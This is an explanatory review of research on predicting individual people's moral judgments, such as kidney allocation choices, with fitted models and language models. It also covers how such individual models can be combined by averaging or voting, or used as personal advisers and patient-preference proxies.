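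If a person's answers depend on how the question is put, someone who favours copying can record that uncertainty by having the model predict a wide range of answers and leave the decision to the person. Someone who favours correction can respond that a view formed after careful thought is still the person's own. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people with unformed preferences should keep answering questions until their views settle. But views can settle because people want to be consistent with their first few answers, rather than because they have thought the question through.

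An experiment could help tell these apart. Researchers could randomly assign people to opening questions that make it easy to favour either dependents or years of life, then have everyone judge the same 60 pairs a week later. If the two groups' fitted weights were about the same, the opening questions would have done little to shape people's views. If the weights differed but each person's answers were stable, that stability would be poor evidence that the person had held the view before the survey.

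## Can a large language model predict an individual's moral judgments?

A model fitted from scratch needs dozens of answers from each person, and a week later the person may answer some of the questions differently. A large language model might need fewer answers. It is trained to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text, which includes many arguments about who deserves what. It can also process a case described in ordinary words, so nobody has to choose a list of features first. But it starts with no information about the particular person, and there are five common ways to supply it.

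| Method | What the language model receives |
|---|---|
| Demographic description | "You are a 52-year-old man from Ohio" |
| Value profile | "Thinks dependents matter only if they are young" |
| Past answers | Twenty of the person's earlier choices between two patients |
| Interview transcript | Two hours of talk about the person's life and opinions |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on people's answers |

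The first four methods add text about the person to the prompt without changing the model. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. One person's 60 answers are very little data for fine-tuning, so researchers usually pool answers from many people. This produces a population-level model unless each training example also includes something about the person who gave the answer.

Demographic descriptions are the easiest option, but also the crudest. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used this kind of description for scenarios about behaviour at work. Their prompt gives the person's age and gender, says they are in Germany, and can add that they are a student. Two 30-year-old women who aren't students would get exactly the same prompt, so the model's answers for them would differ only by chance.

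### Twenty kidney choices in the prompt

The most direct test is in an appendix to *Who Gets the Kidney?*. It uses the survey in which 132 people each judged 40 random pairs of patients. The researchers put 20 of a person's choices into the prompt, told the model that its job was to represent that person's values, and asked it to choose as that person would in the other 20 pairs. For comparison, they also ran the test without the examples.

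| Language model | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9% | 61.0% |
| Average | 58.6% | 58.4% |

On average, the examples made no difference. The decision tree and the small neural network fitted to the same 20 answers reached 77% and 82%, so the answers contained enough information to predict from. When people could also flip a coin, the examples raised the language models' average only from 46.5% to 47.8%.

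Each score is based on 2,640 predictions, so chance alone would rarely change a score by more than about three points. The gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the loss for DeepSeek-V3 are therefore probably real.

One possible explanation, which the researchers did not test, is that the models fall back on their own preferences. In the paper's other experiments, both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever else differed, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. On the Duke pairs, the models' choices matched people's in the undisputed cases but often favoured the less popular patient in the disputed ones. The models gave more weight than people did to years of life and working hours, and less to waiting time. If 20 examples only partly override these preferences, the predictions will be worst on the disputed pairs, where a model of the individual would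 be most useful.

All eight models date from 2024 and 2025. Nobody seems to have published the same test on the models of late 2026, so these scores don't show how well current models do. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the newest of the eight, gained nearly six points from the examples, and seven when people could flip a coin, so a rerun with current models might well produce better results.

In the same paper, the researchers also fine-tuned four open models on the first 30 answers of all 132 people and had them predict the last 10. The best, Qwen-3-14B, rose from 58.0% to 76.7%. But the training examples described only the patients, not the person choosing, so the model learned what people in general tend to choose. A small network and a decision tree fitted only to this data set did just as well, at 76.6% and 77.6%. Fine-tuning on the coin-flip answers also taught the models to flip coins, but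 mostly in the wrong places, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which the person had flipped one.

### Interviews with a thousand people

More favourable evidence comes from a study of attitudes. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of topics including politics, religion and family, twice, two weeks apart. The researchers have since redone the analysis with a current model, Claude Opus 5.5. They varied the material about each person in the prompt and had the model answer 150 of the survey's questions as that person. The prompt never included the person's answer to the question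 being predicted.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic description | 60.4% |
| The person's own short self-description | 59.7% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same material, with a fine-tuned open model | 75.2% |
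| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Using a person's demographics raised accuracy by one point over predicting the same answer for everyone, and using their interview raised it by ten. Much of the interview was unnecessary, since accuracy fell only to 67.1% when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript.

An earlier version of the study reported a much higher figure, 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was the simulations' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency over two weeks. In the newer data, giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75% on that scale (59.3 / 79.5).

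Gradient-boosted trees, a conventional method, matched the language model, reaching 72.6% from demographics and the other survey answers. Unlike Claude, they had to learn from other people's answers to the question they were predicting, so the language model's advantage is that it can attempt questions nobody has answered yet.

The study did not ask about moral dilemmas. Its closest test was five games played for real money, including one in which the participant decides how much to share. Interviews did not improve predictions of these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics alone, 0.29 with interviews and surveys, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. When people repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The simulations' choices were too close to whatever earned the most money. Van Baar and colleagues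 predicted repayments in their trust game well using two numbers per person, which they fitted to dozens of that person's own repayments. Past choices may therefore predict a person's later choices better than what they say about themselves.

More information about a person does not always improve predictions. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) analyses Twin-2K-500, a dataset in which about 2,000 Americans each answered 500 questions. Predictions were 76.5% accurate with demographics alone and 75.7% accurate with 500 of the person's own answers added. This seems to contradict Park and colleagues, who found that adding survey answers improved accuracy by nine points. The results may differ partly because Park and colleagues predicted attitudes from other attitudes, whereas Twin-2K-500 mixes personality questionnaires, reasoning tests and economic choices.

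Selecting the relevant answers may also improve predictions. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) used the same data to predict answers in a task about product prices. Replacing the full transcript with a learned summary of which answers mattered, and in which direction, raised a small model's accuracy from 57.3% to 62.3%. Whether this would help with moral questions is unknown.

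### Values and psychology experiments

In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) tested predictions that were closer to moral judgment. They turned answers to the World Values Survey into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". They then gave ten language models 200 of a person's statements and had them pick that person's likely answers to 39 other questions. For the 800 people tested, accuracy ranged from 56% to 65%. GPT-4o scored 54.8% with no information about the person and 63.5% with the 200 statements.

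That is a real gain, but always giving the most common answer worldwide scored 65.0%, slightly better than any of the ten. Finding the respondents most similar to each person and taking their majority answer scored 73.7%. A small open model fine-tuned on other people's statements reached 74.7%. So the statements carry information about individuals, but the language models of 2024 used it poorly until they had learned how other people's answers correlate.

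GPT-4o did better on the questions about ethical values and norms, where the statements raised its accuracy from 65.5% to 77.8%. Some of that score probably comes from norms that most people share.

A value profile squeezes a person's past answers into a few sentences. In the method of Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, one language model reads some of a person's ratings and describes the values behind them. A second model, fine-tuned on other people's ratings, predicts the rest from that description. The researchers measured how much a description helps by

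information = average of log(probability with the description) − average of log(probability without it)

where each probability is the one the model gave to the person's actual answer. Suppose the typical probability is 50% with no information, 60% with the profile and 64% with the past ratings themselves. In bits, the profile is worth log₂(0.60 / 0.50) = 0.26 and the ratings log₂(0.64 / 0.50) = 0.36, so the profile keeps about 74% of the information.

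In the four largest of the six data sets, real profiles kept more than 70%. Demographics added little except on political opinions. Another advantage of a profile is that the person can read and change it. However, several values can explain the same ratings, so the first model may pick the wrong one.

One of the six data sets contains moral judgments, but each "rater" in it is a value, a right or a duty, not a person. For the choice not to get a vaccine, a profile that stressed individual liberty led the model to predict "moral" with 92% probability, and one that put the collective good first led it to predict "immoral" with 94%. This shows that a language model can apply a stated value to a case, but not whether a real person's profile would predict that person's moral judgments.

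In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuning on a much larger scale, training a version of Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants in psychology experiments. According to Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, the model predicted choices better than every specialised model it was compared with. Pirolli describes the 160 experiments as typical cognitive tasks, so Centaur is weak evidence about moral judgments.

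Researchers also disagree about what Centaur's success means. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Binz and colleagues took the model's match with human behaviour as a sign of a deeper match with human cognition. Pirolli argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour with no cognition in it, which is a complaint about process fidelity.

| Study | Moral judgments? | Real individuals? | Main result |
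|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Gets the Kidney?* | Yes | Yes | 51% to 64% with 20 examples |
| Park and colleagues | No, attitudes and money games | Yes | 72.8% on attitudes, no gain on games |
| Jiang and colleagues | Partly, as one of 13 topics | Yes | 56% to 65% with 200 statements |
| Sorensen and colleagues | In one data set | Not in that one | Profiles keep over 70% of the information |
| Binz and colleagues | Mainly other tasks | Yes | Better than specialised models |

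The only study here that tested individual people's choices in moral dilemmas used old models and had a discouraging result. The study that used a current model did not include moral dilemmas.

### Typical answers and unusual people

When a language model has little information about someone, it tends to answer as a generic person would. Park and colleagues compared their simulations of 200 participants with a simulation that received no information about anyone. Given only demographics, the model agreed with this generic simulation 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, it agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the actual person 73% of the time. Stereotyping is therefore partly due to missing information, and a designer can reduce it by asking people more questions.

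Models' answers also vary less than people's. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, 17.3% of people's answers about 14 pairs of patients who needed a kidney went against the majority. When each model was asked about the same pairs 60 times, only 0.2% to 6.2% of its answers did. That comparison is a little unfair, because it sets one model's repeated answers against those of many different people. But Park and colleagues simulated each person separately, and answers based on demographics still had only 70% of the real spread. Using interviews and surveys raised this to 87%. Newer models aren't necessarily better in this respect, since the older GPT-4o showed little of this narrowing.

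A model whose answers vary little can still predict one person well, because always giving the likelier answer scores best, as it did for the surgeon who chose A in 12 of 20 presentations. Problems arise when someone treats such guesses as a picture of public opinion, or when the model assigns a probability near 100% to an answer that should get 70%. The fine-tuned models of Sorensen and colleagues did well on the second point, because the probabilities they gave matched how often they were right.

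A language model's predictions are still worse for someone with unusual views, because it pulls them towards the average. A hierarchical model does this too, but its designer can see how strong the pull is and test other settings, whereas nobody sets the strength of the pull in a language model.

### The same case in other words

Like other neural networks, language models can change their answer when the patients are listed in a different order, though the order should make no difference. When *Who Gets the Kidney?* described patient B first, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient in 5 of 14 pairs and GPT-4o in one, while Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. Nearly all the changes came in pairs where the patients had different numbers of dependents. Averaging over both orders works here too, but averaging over wordings is harder because a case can be worded in many more than two ways.

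van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured the effect of wording on 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask who was in the wrong. Small edits, such as a changed detail about the weather, altered 7.5% of four models' verdicts, which is about as often as the models disagreed with themselves anyway. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. The format of the instructions mattered most. On a smaller sample, a model gave the same verdict under all three formats only 35.7% of the time.

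These 2025 models were judging the cases themselves, not predicting a particular person's judgments. Including someone's past answers in the prompt might make a model's predictions more consistent, or it might add more wording that could sway them.

People's judgments also change with how a dilemma is described, so a good model of a person should change its answer when that person would. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) took dilemmas about breaking a moral rule and added one of three things: a reminder of the good consequences, a vivid description of suffering, or a family tie to the person at risk. Most of the 22 language models responded most strongly to the consequences. In a survey of 132 people, the family tie had the largest effect, raising approval of breaking the rule by 12 points, and the consequences had the smallest, at 8. Models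 that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift with them, so a test using one version of each dilemma would miss this error. The survey compared averages, so how well a model follows one person's shifts is still unmeasured.

### Can its explanation be trusted?

A language model will readily explain a prediction, for example by writing that this person would choose A because A has waited longer. But the model generates the explanation as text, just as it generates the prediction, and waiting time may not have affected the prediction at all. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva note that explanations may be rationalisations of a verdict the model has already reached.

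A model can predict a judgment correctly but give the wrong reasons for it. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected judgments and reasons from people and language models on 500 moral cases. The models often agreed with the majority's verdict, but they gave reasons such as harm, respect, justice and promise-keeping in different proportions from people. An accuracy score would not show this difference in reasoning.

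A simple way to partly check a model's explanation is to change the fact it cites. If the model cites A's longer wait, the designer can make the two waits equal and ask again. If the prediction and its probability don't change, the explanation was probably false. Value profiles are more reliable as explanations because the profile is written before the prediction and is the only information the second model has about the person. Another language model, shown two profiles and two sets of predicted probabilities for a moral case, matched them correctly 91.7% of the time, so the predictions do reflect the content of the profiles. Sorensen and colleagues did not run that test with human readers, and a prediction can follow a profile faithfully even when the profile describes the person wrongly.

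### Let one model read and another predict

In the kidney test, the language models predicted individuals badly and the small fitted models did much better. But small models can't take free text as input. In a hybrid design, a language model turns the text into features, and a small model fitted to the person's own answers makes the prediction.

Suppose a note about a patient reads: "On dialysis for five years, looks after her elderly father, hopes to return to part-time work." The language model would record five years of waiting and one elderly dependent. It should leave weekly work hours blank, since the note doesn't give them. It could also turn the user's reasons into features. If a user says that waiting counts only from the fifth year, the language model would add a feature for years waited beyond the fourth, and the user's choices would determine its weight.

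The small model then gives the same prediction for any wording of the note that yields the same features. Its explanation is the sum that produced the prediction. The user can also check each recorded fact against the note, which is much easier than checking a verdict.

Reading errors are the main weakness. To compare two patients with five features each, the language model has to read ten facts. If it misreads one fact in 20, and the errors are independent, about 40% of pairs will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Many of these mistakes won't change the answer, but some will. With the invented weights used for patients A and B at the start, A leads by 0.3 points and a year of waiting is worth 0.3, so a one-year misreading in B's favour would erase A's lead and make the prediction 50/50. The language model may also overlook an unusual reason, leaving the small model without a feature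 for it.

The study closest to this hybrid design is Wojtowicz and colleagues' work on everyday dilemmas, which drew dimensions from a language model's reasons and fitted ten weights per person to them. Its success supports using a language model to find the features, but doesn't show whether the hybrid would predict better than a language model that predicts judgments directly.

*Learning Moral Diversity* tested a similar approach on the moral labels people gave tweets. BERT, a much smaller and older language model, processes the tweet, and a small extra layer for each annotator adjusts the result. In one version, the layer can only raise or lower the predicted chance that the annotator will use each label. In the other, it can also recombine BERT's outputs. Both versions predicted individual annotators' labels better than BERT without the layer on tweets not used in training. However, labelling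 the moral value in a tweet is a different task from judging what someone ought to do.

The kidney surveys describe patients by a few numbers, so the language model would have no text to process and the hybrid would be the same as the small model. In a useful trial, researchers would rewrite the descriptions of the same patients as short notes, then give a current language model and the hybrid the same 20 answers from each person. Comparing the hybrid's score with the small model's score on the original numbers would show how much accuracy the hybrid loses by working from notes.

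## How can individual models guide a shared decision?

A hospital needs one policy for allocating kidneys, and a car maker needs one program for its cars. Neither can follow a different rule for every member of the public, so building a separate model of each person may look like wasted effort.

One option is to have the models vote. When a kidney becomes available, each person's model ranks the patients who could receive it, and a voting rule combines the rankings. In *Social Choice for Moral AI*, Conitzer traces this idea to a 2017 paper he wrote with Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Jana Schaich Borg and others. The hospital can also see from the votes whether patient A won by 90 to 10 or by 52 to 48, and whose models were on the losing side. Pooled weights, like those in the 2020 kidney exchange study, don't show how many people's models disagreed or whose they were.

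### From 1.3 million voters to one formula

The first large system of this kind used data from the Moral Machine. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built it in four steps:

1. Collect comparisons. They had 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 visitors, or about 14 each.
2. Learn a model of each visitor. This was a linear score with 23 features, such as the number of pregnant women in a group. A close relative of the Bradley–Terry model turned the scores into probabilities.
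3. Summarise the models by averaging all 1.3 million sets of weights.
4. Choose. When a car faces a dilemma, it scores the options with the average weights and picks the highest.

The researchers prove that the last step gives the same result as a vote. The averaged model implies a spread of rankings, and the option with the highest score would be a winner under any of the common voting rules applied to those rankings. One such rule is the Borda count, which, with five options, gives four points to each voter's first choice, three to the second, and so on down to zero for the last.

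The third step removes disagreement by averaging the individual models into one, because the car has no time to run a million models. To test how much this matters, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model with a Borda vote of the individual models on 3,000 test dilemmas. The two methods gave the same option 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten.

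These figures compare two ways of combining the models and don't show that the models represent people's judgments accurately. The researchers concede that 14 answers per person may be too few. In their simulations with 20 voters, 10 features and five options, the learned models picked the true winner 84.3% of the time after 30 answers per voter and 92.4% after 100.

### Models that people built and checked themselves

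In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues kept the models separate and let them vote on every case. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food to organisations such as food pantries. For each donation, the charity has to choose between a shorter drive for the volunteer and a recipient in greater need. The system had 23 models, representing three staff members, eight recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers.

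Participants first judged 40 to 50 random pairs of recipients, and these judgments were used to fit a linear scoring model for each person. They then wrote their own scoring rule, giving points for features such as travel time and poverty rate. Writing the rule made some of them reconsider their views. One volunteer, V1, had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, but decided while writing the rule that size shouldn't matter. Thirteen participants then judged another 50 to 100 pairs to retrain their fitted models. Finally, participants saw graphs of both models, unlabelled, along with the cases where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's own judgments, and picked the model that represented them better.

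Of the 15 people who finished, ten picked the fitted model and five picked their own written rule. For the 14 with published figures, the fitted models matched an average of 83% of new answers and the written rules 78%. Results varied widely between people. For one volunteer, the fitted model matched only 56% and the written rule 80%. For R2, who ran a shelter, the fitted model matched 90% and the written rule 76%. R2 still chose the written rule, because R2 thought that policy should come from principles and didn't trust answers about single cases.

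A Borda count then combined the models' rankings, giving some models more weight than others. Participants thought that influence should depend on people's roles, and on average gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. There were three staff members and six donors, so one staff member's model counted more than eight times as much as one donor's. A human dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients, with each group's average ranking, and makes the final choice.

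Keeping the models separate showed the charity's staff that, contrary to their assumption, short drives were not what several volunteers cared about most. Openness also had a drawback, since one volunteer trusted the organisation less after seeing how little weight the staff gave to poverty and access to food.

Lee and colleagues also ran the system on 1,760 past donations. On a scale of inequality from 0 (every recipient gets the same number of donations) to 100 (one gets them all), it scored 42, against 68 for the dispatchers' real decisions. The median trip was 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. These results are encouraging, but a simulation can't show whether volunteers would have accepted the trips. The researchers compared the system only with the dispatchers and with random choice, so a single pooled model might have done just as well. Staff at the recipient organisations stood in for the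 people who eat the food, who had no models of their own.

### Three people and two patients

Averaging and voting can give the kidney to different patients. For example, suppose three invented people are choosing between patients A and B from the first section, and they differ only in how much they value a year of life. A positive lead favours A.

| | Weight on a year of life | A's lead | Vote |
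|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.10 | +0.3 | A |
| Second person | 0.20 | −0.7 | B |
| Third person | 0.12 | +0.1 | A |
| Average weights | 0.14 | −0.1 | B |

A wins the vote two to one, but the average weights favour B because the second person's preference for B is stronger than the other two people's preferences for A combined.

The vote that Noothigattu and colleagues used for comparison would also pick B. Each model votes for A with the predicted probability that the person would choose A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the three probabilities are 57%, 33% and 52%, which average 48%. The 98.2% agreement they report is therefore between averaging and a vote that already reflects strength of preference. Agreement might have been lower if each model had cast one whole vote.

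Whether strength should count is a moral question, but there is also a technical problem because different people's scores are not on a common scale. The size of a fitted weight depends partly on how consistently the person answers. If the second person had wavered more, all of their weights might have been half as large. Their lead for B would then shrink to 0.35, and the average would narrowly favour A, even though their values had not changed.

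A designer can rescale everyone's weights to the same overall size, but the result then depends on the units, such as whether the survey counts waiting time in months or years. Conitzer describes a method for combining exchange rates whose result doesn't depend on the units. Suppose three people each give three rates linking gasoline use, trash and cleared forest. The first person's rates are 100, 2 and 200, which fit together because 100 × 2 = 200. The second gives 300, 1 and 300, and the third gives 200, 3 and 600. The medians are 200, 2 and 300, which don't fit together. Conitzer's method finds the consistent rates closest to everyone's on a logarithmic scale, which here are 200, 2 and 400.

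Voting needs no common scale because it uses only the order in which each model ranks the patients, but this means a mild preference counts as much as a strong one. Researchers measure the resulting loss of welfare as distortion, which *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) defines as the worst-case ratio between the total welfare of the best option and that of the option chosen. This measure still makes sense only if different people's welfare can be meaningfully added together.

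Another weakness of Borda votes is that removing losing options can change the winner. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, half of the voters rank five options X, U, V, Y, W, and the other half rank them Y, W, X, U, V. For each pair of voters, one from each half, X gets six points and Y gets five, so X wins. If U and V drop out, Y beats X by three points to two. In a hospital, whether two patients are on the list could change who gets the kidney, even if neither of them would get it. Average weights give each patient a score that doesn't depend on the other patients, so this can't happen.

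### When the same people keep losing

A person may accept losing one vote, but a hospital makes the same kind of decision hundreds of times. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) study a population of two groups, where everyone in a group has the same weights. They treat each group's weights as an arrow of fixed length and use the angle between the arrows to measure disagreement. At 90°, the groups disagree on half of all pairs of options, if the options are spread evenly in every direction.

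Even when everyone answers honestly, averaging gives the minority less than its share. The table shows how often a 30% minority gets its way in disputed cases, as calculated from the geometry. The last column gives the results for a different kind of average, the angular mean.

| Angle between the groups | Majority vote on each pair | Average weights | Angular mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0% | 28% | 30% |
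| 90° | 0% | 26% | 30% |
| 150° | 0% | 13% | 30% |

The second column counts against the idea that individual models protect minorities. Voting makes the minority's losses visible, but the larger group still wins every dispute, because a Borda vote between two patients is a majority vote.

*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) introduces the angular mean, which minimises the squared angle to people's weights rather than the squared distance, as the ordinary average does. With two groups, it lies 30% of the way from the majority's arrow to the minority's, which is why the minority wins 30% of disputes. The researchers prove that, with any number of groups, a group with a share α of the population agrees with the resulting rule on at least a share α of all pairs, again if the options are evenly spread.

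That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because two unrelated rankings agree on half of all pairs. Baharav and colleagues tested five ways of combining the fitted weights of 404 people who had judged kidney patients. All five far exceeded the guarantee. They did about equally well because most people's weights were fairly similar. But the published scores imply that the worst-served person agreed with the result on only about a third of pairs. When the researchers kept only the two features that divided people most, that figure fell below 0.1% for the ordinary average and below 1% for the angular mean.

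The figure was about 19% for Proportional Sequential Borda, a rule that needs the individual models at each decision. It puts the Borda winner first, reduces the voting weight of the people who helped that option win, and repeats this for the next place. People who lost the first round therefore have more say in the second. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* applied proportional rules to a long series of decisions, using Moral Machine models of whole countries.

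Drawing one person's model at random for each decision is another way to be proportional, and it gives nobody a reason to lie. Feffer and colleagues note the usual objection that this leaves too much to chance. One can also object to proportionality itself. If 10% of people would deny kidneys to patients with a criminal record, a proportional rule gives that view some influence over who lives. The hospital can prevent this by leaving criminal records out of the models, but then it has overruled those people before the vote.

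Language models raise the same problem. According to Baharav and colleagues, developers usually pool many evaluators' judgments and fit one model to them. The angular mean and sequential voting both require a separate model of each evaluator, so a developer has to record who gave each answer and collect enough answers from each person to fit it. Baharav and colleagues leave open how close a pooled model could come to the same proportionality. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a Borda vote, modelled on WeBuildAI, for systems assembled from many contributors' models, but does not implement one.

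### Answers meant to sway the result

People who know how their answers will be combined may exaggerate. In the three-person example, the first person could claim to weight a year of life at 0.06 instead of 0.10. A's lead in the average would then rise from −0.1 to slightly above zero, and A would get the kidney.

Feffer and colleagues show what happens if both groups report strategically. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average equal its own true weights. A stable outcome, in which neither group can gain by changing its report, doesn't always exist, but when it does, the majority wins every dispute. Members of a group don't need to coordinate, as long as they know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups.

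In a vote between two patients, lying about which one you prefer can only hurt that patient's chances. With three or more, a Borda voter can gain by ranking a strong rival to their favorite last, so Feffer and colleagues point out that replacing averages with a Borda count doesn't necessarily stop people from gaining by lying. Cheating is harder through a fitted model, because the person has to distort dozens of answers in a way that will help them in cases they haven't seen. It is easier when people write their own rules or can see what others want, and Lee and colleagues showed participants the average models of the other groups. The food pantries in their study also stood to gain from the result, as patients would in a kidney vote.

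### Do the errors cancel out?

Every individual model makes mistakes, and these carry over into the collective decision. The usual defence is that a vote cancels them out. Suppose 61 people prefer A, 40 prefer B, and each person's model is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. A will still win the models' vote about 99.7% of the time. If the true split is 51 to 50, B will win about 45% of the time, though almost half of the people prefer B anyway.

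*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general result for the Borda count. If one option is well ahead of another in people's true rankings, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows.

They also prove that rules based on pairwise majorities lack this protection. Suppose 55% of people rank X first and Y second among many options, while the other 45% rank Y first and X last. A model can easily swap X and Y for the first group, who rank them next to each other, but is less likely to do so for the second group, who rank them far apart. If the models swap them for a fifth of the first group and nobody in the second, X's support falls to 44% and it loses its majority over Y. The Borda count puts Y ahead both before and after the errors, so it is robust here, but it goes against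 the preference of 55% of people.

The proof assumes that the models' errors are independent, but they may not be. If every model is a linear score, they will all miss the same thresholds. Suppose that 20 of the 61 people who prefer A do so because of a threshold, and their models all predict B. Even if every other prediction is right, B wins 60 to 41. Adding more voters of the same kind would not correct the result, but would make it look more certain.

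The same holds for people's own mistakes. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from careless or poorly informed visitors to cancel out, and Conitzer suggests that a vote might do better than any single person because individual errors are "voted out". That is plausible for slips and for wavering on close pairs, but voting would not remove a prejudice that most people share. Hostility to Roma people, for example, is common in much of Europe and a majority view in some places, so averaging would preserve it. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) contrasts moral judgments with a famous contest to guess the weight of an ox, where the average guess was very close to a true weight that anyone could check.

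### Discussing first, then combining

In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people, usually selected by lottery, hear evidence and question experts before they recommend a policy. Unlike a vote of models, which combines the judgments people already have, an assembly gives people a chance to change their judgments first. This could correct some shared errors that voting can't, such as a false belief about how long patients survive on dialysis. Feffer and colleagues cite arguments that discussion combined with voting leads to better outcomes than voting alone.

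An assembly can't meet every time a kidney becomes available, though, and its members may defer to whoever speaks most confidently. Combining assemblies with individual models could help. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a process for dividing a budget in which participants review 30 proposals on their own, attend a workshop, vote individually, and decide together how an algorithm should balance their separate votes against shared values. Each person then gets a receipt showing how the algorithm spent their share of a virtual budget. A kidney assembly could likewise discuss which features should count, then have each member build a model to vote on later cases. Members could get receipts showing how often their model was outvoted.

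But after several days of evidence and argument, the members may no longer think like the public the lottery drew them from. People who didn't attend could fairly complain that the models' votes don't reflect their views.

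## Should people rely on a model of their own moral judgments?

A person who relies on a model of their own judgments depends on that single model, whereas a vote among thousands of models can still come out right if a few are mistaken. The two main proposals are an adviser, which would compare a person's decision with standards they have expressed before, and a proxy, which would predict what a patient who can no longer decide would have chosen. The user can overrule an adviser, but an unconscious patient can't correct a proxy. A proxy predicts people's wishes about their own treatment rather than their judgments about who deserves a kidney, but the modelling problems are much the same.

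### An adviser built from the user's own standards

In 2018 the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor", software that would gather the relevant facts and recommend the option that best fits the user's own moral principles. The idea comes from ideal observer theory, which says roughly that an act is wrong if fully informed, rational and impartial observers would disapprove of it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg based the Duke kidney proposal on the same theory. In their example, a surgeon woken at 3 a.m. to choose a patient could consult a model that leaves out errors the surgeon would reject. They doubt that a hospital ethics committee is always a good substitute, because its members rarely have time to review all the information and can fall into groupthink.

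Simple advisory software could let the surgeon choose first and then compare the choice with the model's prediction. If the model strongly predicted the other choice, the software would show which features led to that prediction, and the surgeon could keep or change the decision.

*Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* (Conitzer, 2024) gives seven reasons, including speed, scale and cost. The one that best fits an adviser is that people decide badly when they are tired, drunk or ill, or have a personal stake. Conitzer imagines software that can hold back an unwise email after a night of drinking. The email tells a friend to ditch the man she has just been talking to. The sender may regret it in the morning, but the warning may also be right, so the software has to weigh the sender's regret against the friend's welfare.

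A model that warns people when they depart from their own considered judgment can be accurate and still give mostly false alarms. Suppose a surgeon slips in this way in 5% of cases, and the model predicts the surgeon's considered judgment correctly 90% of the time, whether or not the surgeon has slipped. In 1,000 decisions, the model will contradict the surgeon 45 times when the surgeon has slipped and 95 times when the surgeon has not, so only about a third of the warnings will be correct. The designer could limit warnings to the half of cases where the model is most certain. If the model is right in 98% of those, about 72% of the warnings will be correct, but the model will miss about half of the slips.

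No published trial seems to have studied surgeons working with models of their own judgments. The nearest evidence comes from the food charity's system, where one volunteer settled on a consistent view about large organisations while writing a scoring rule. That suggests people benefit from spelling out their standards, which they could do without an adviser.

### A proxy for a patient who can no longer decide

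*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Doctors usually ask relatives in this position for a "substituted judgment", meaning the choice the patient would make if she could.

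An older proposal, the patient preference predictor, would estimate S's wishes from those of similar people. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed it in 2014. They suggested using large surveys to link people's treatment preferences to characteristics such as age, gender, education and religion.

Earp and colleagues would instead fine-tune a language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, health records, transcribed conversations with doctors, and answers to questions about hypothetical treatments. Developers could give medical material more influence by training the model on it more times. The model would estimate which treatment the patient would want, how much she would want her family involved, and how certain she would be about both. It might predict that S would want feeding to continue, even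 if most women like her would not.

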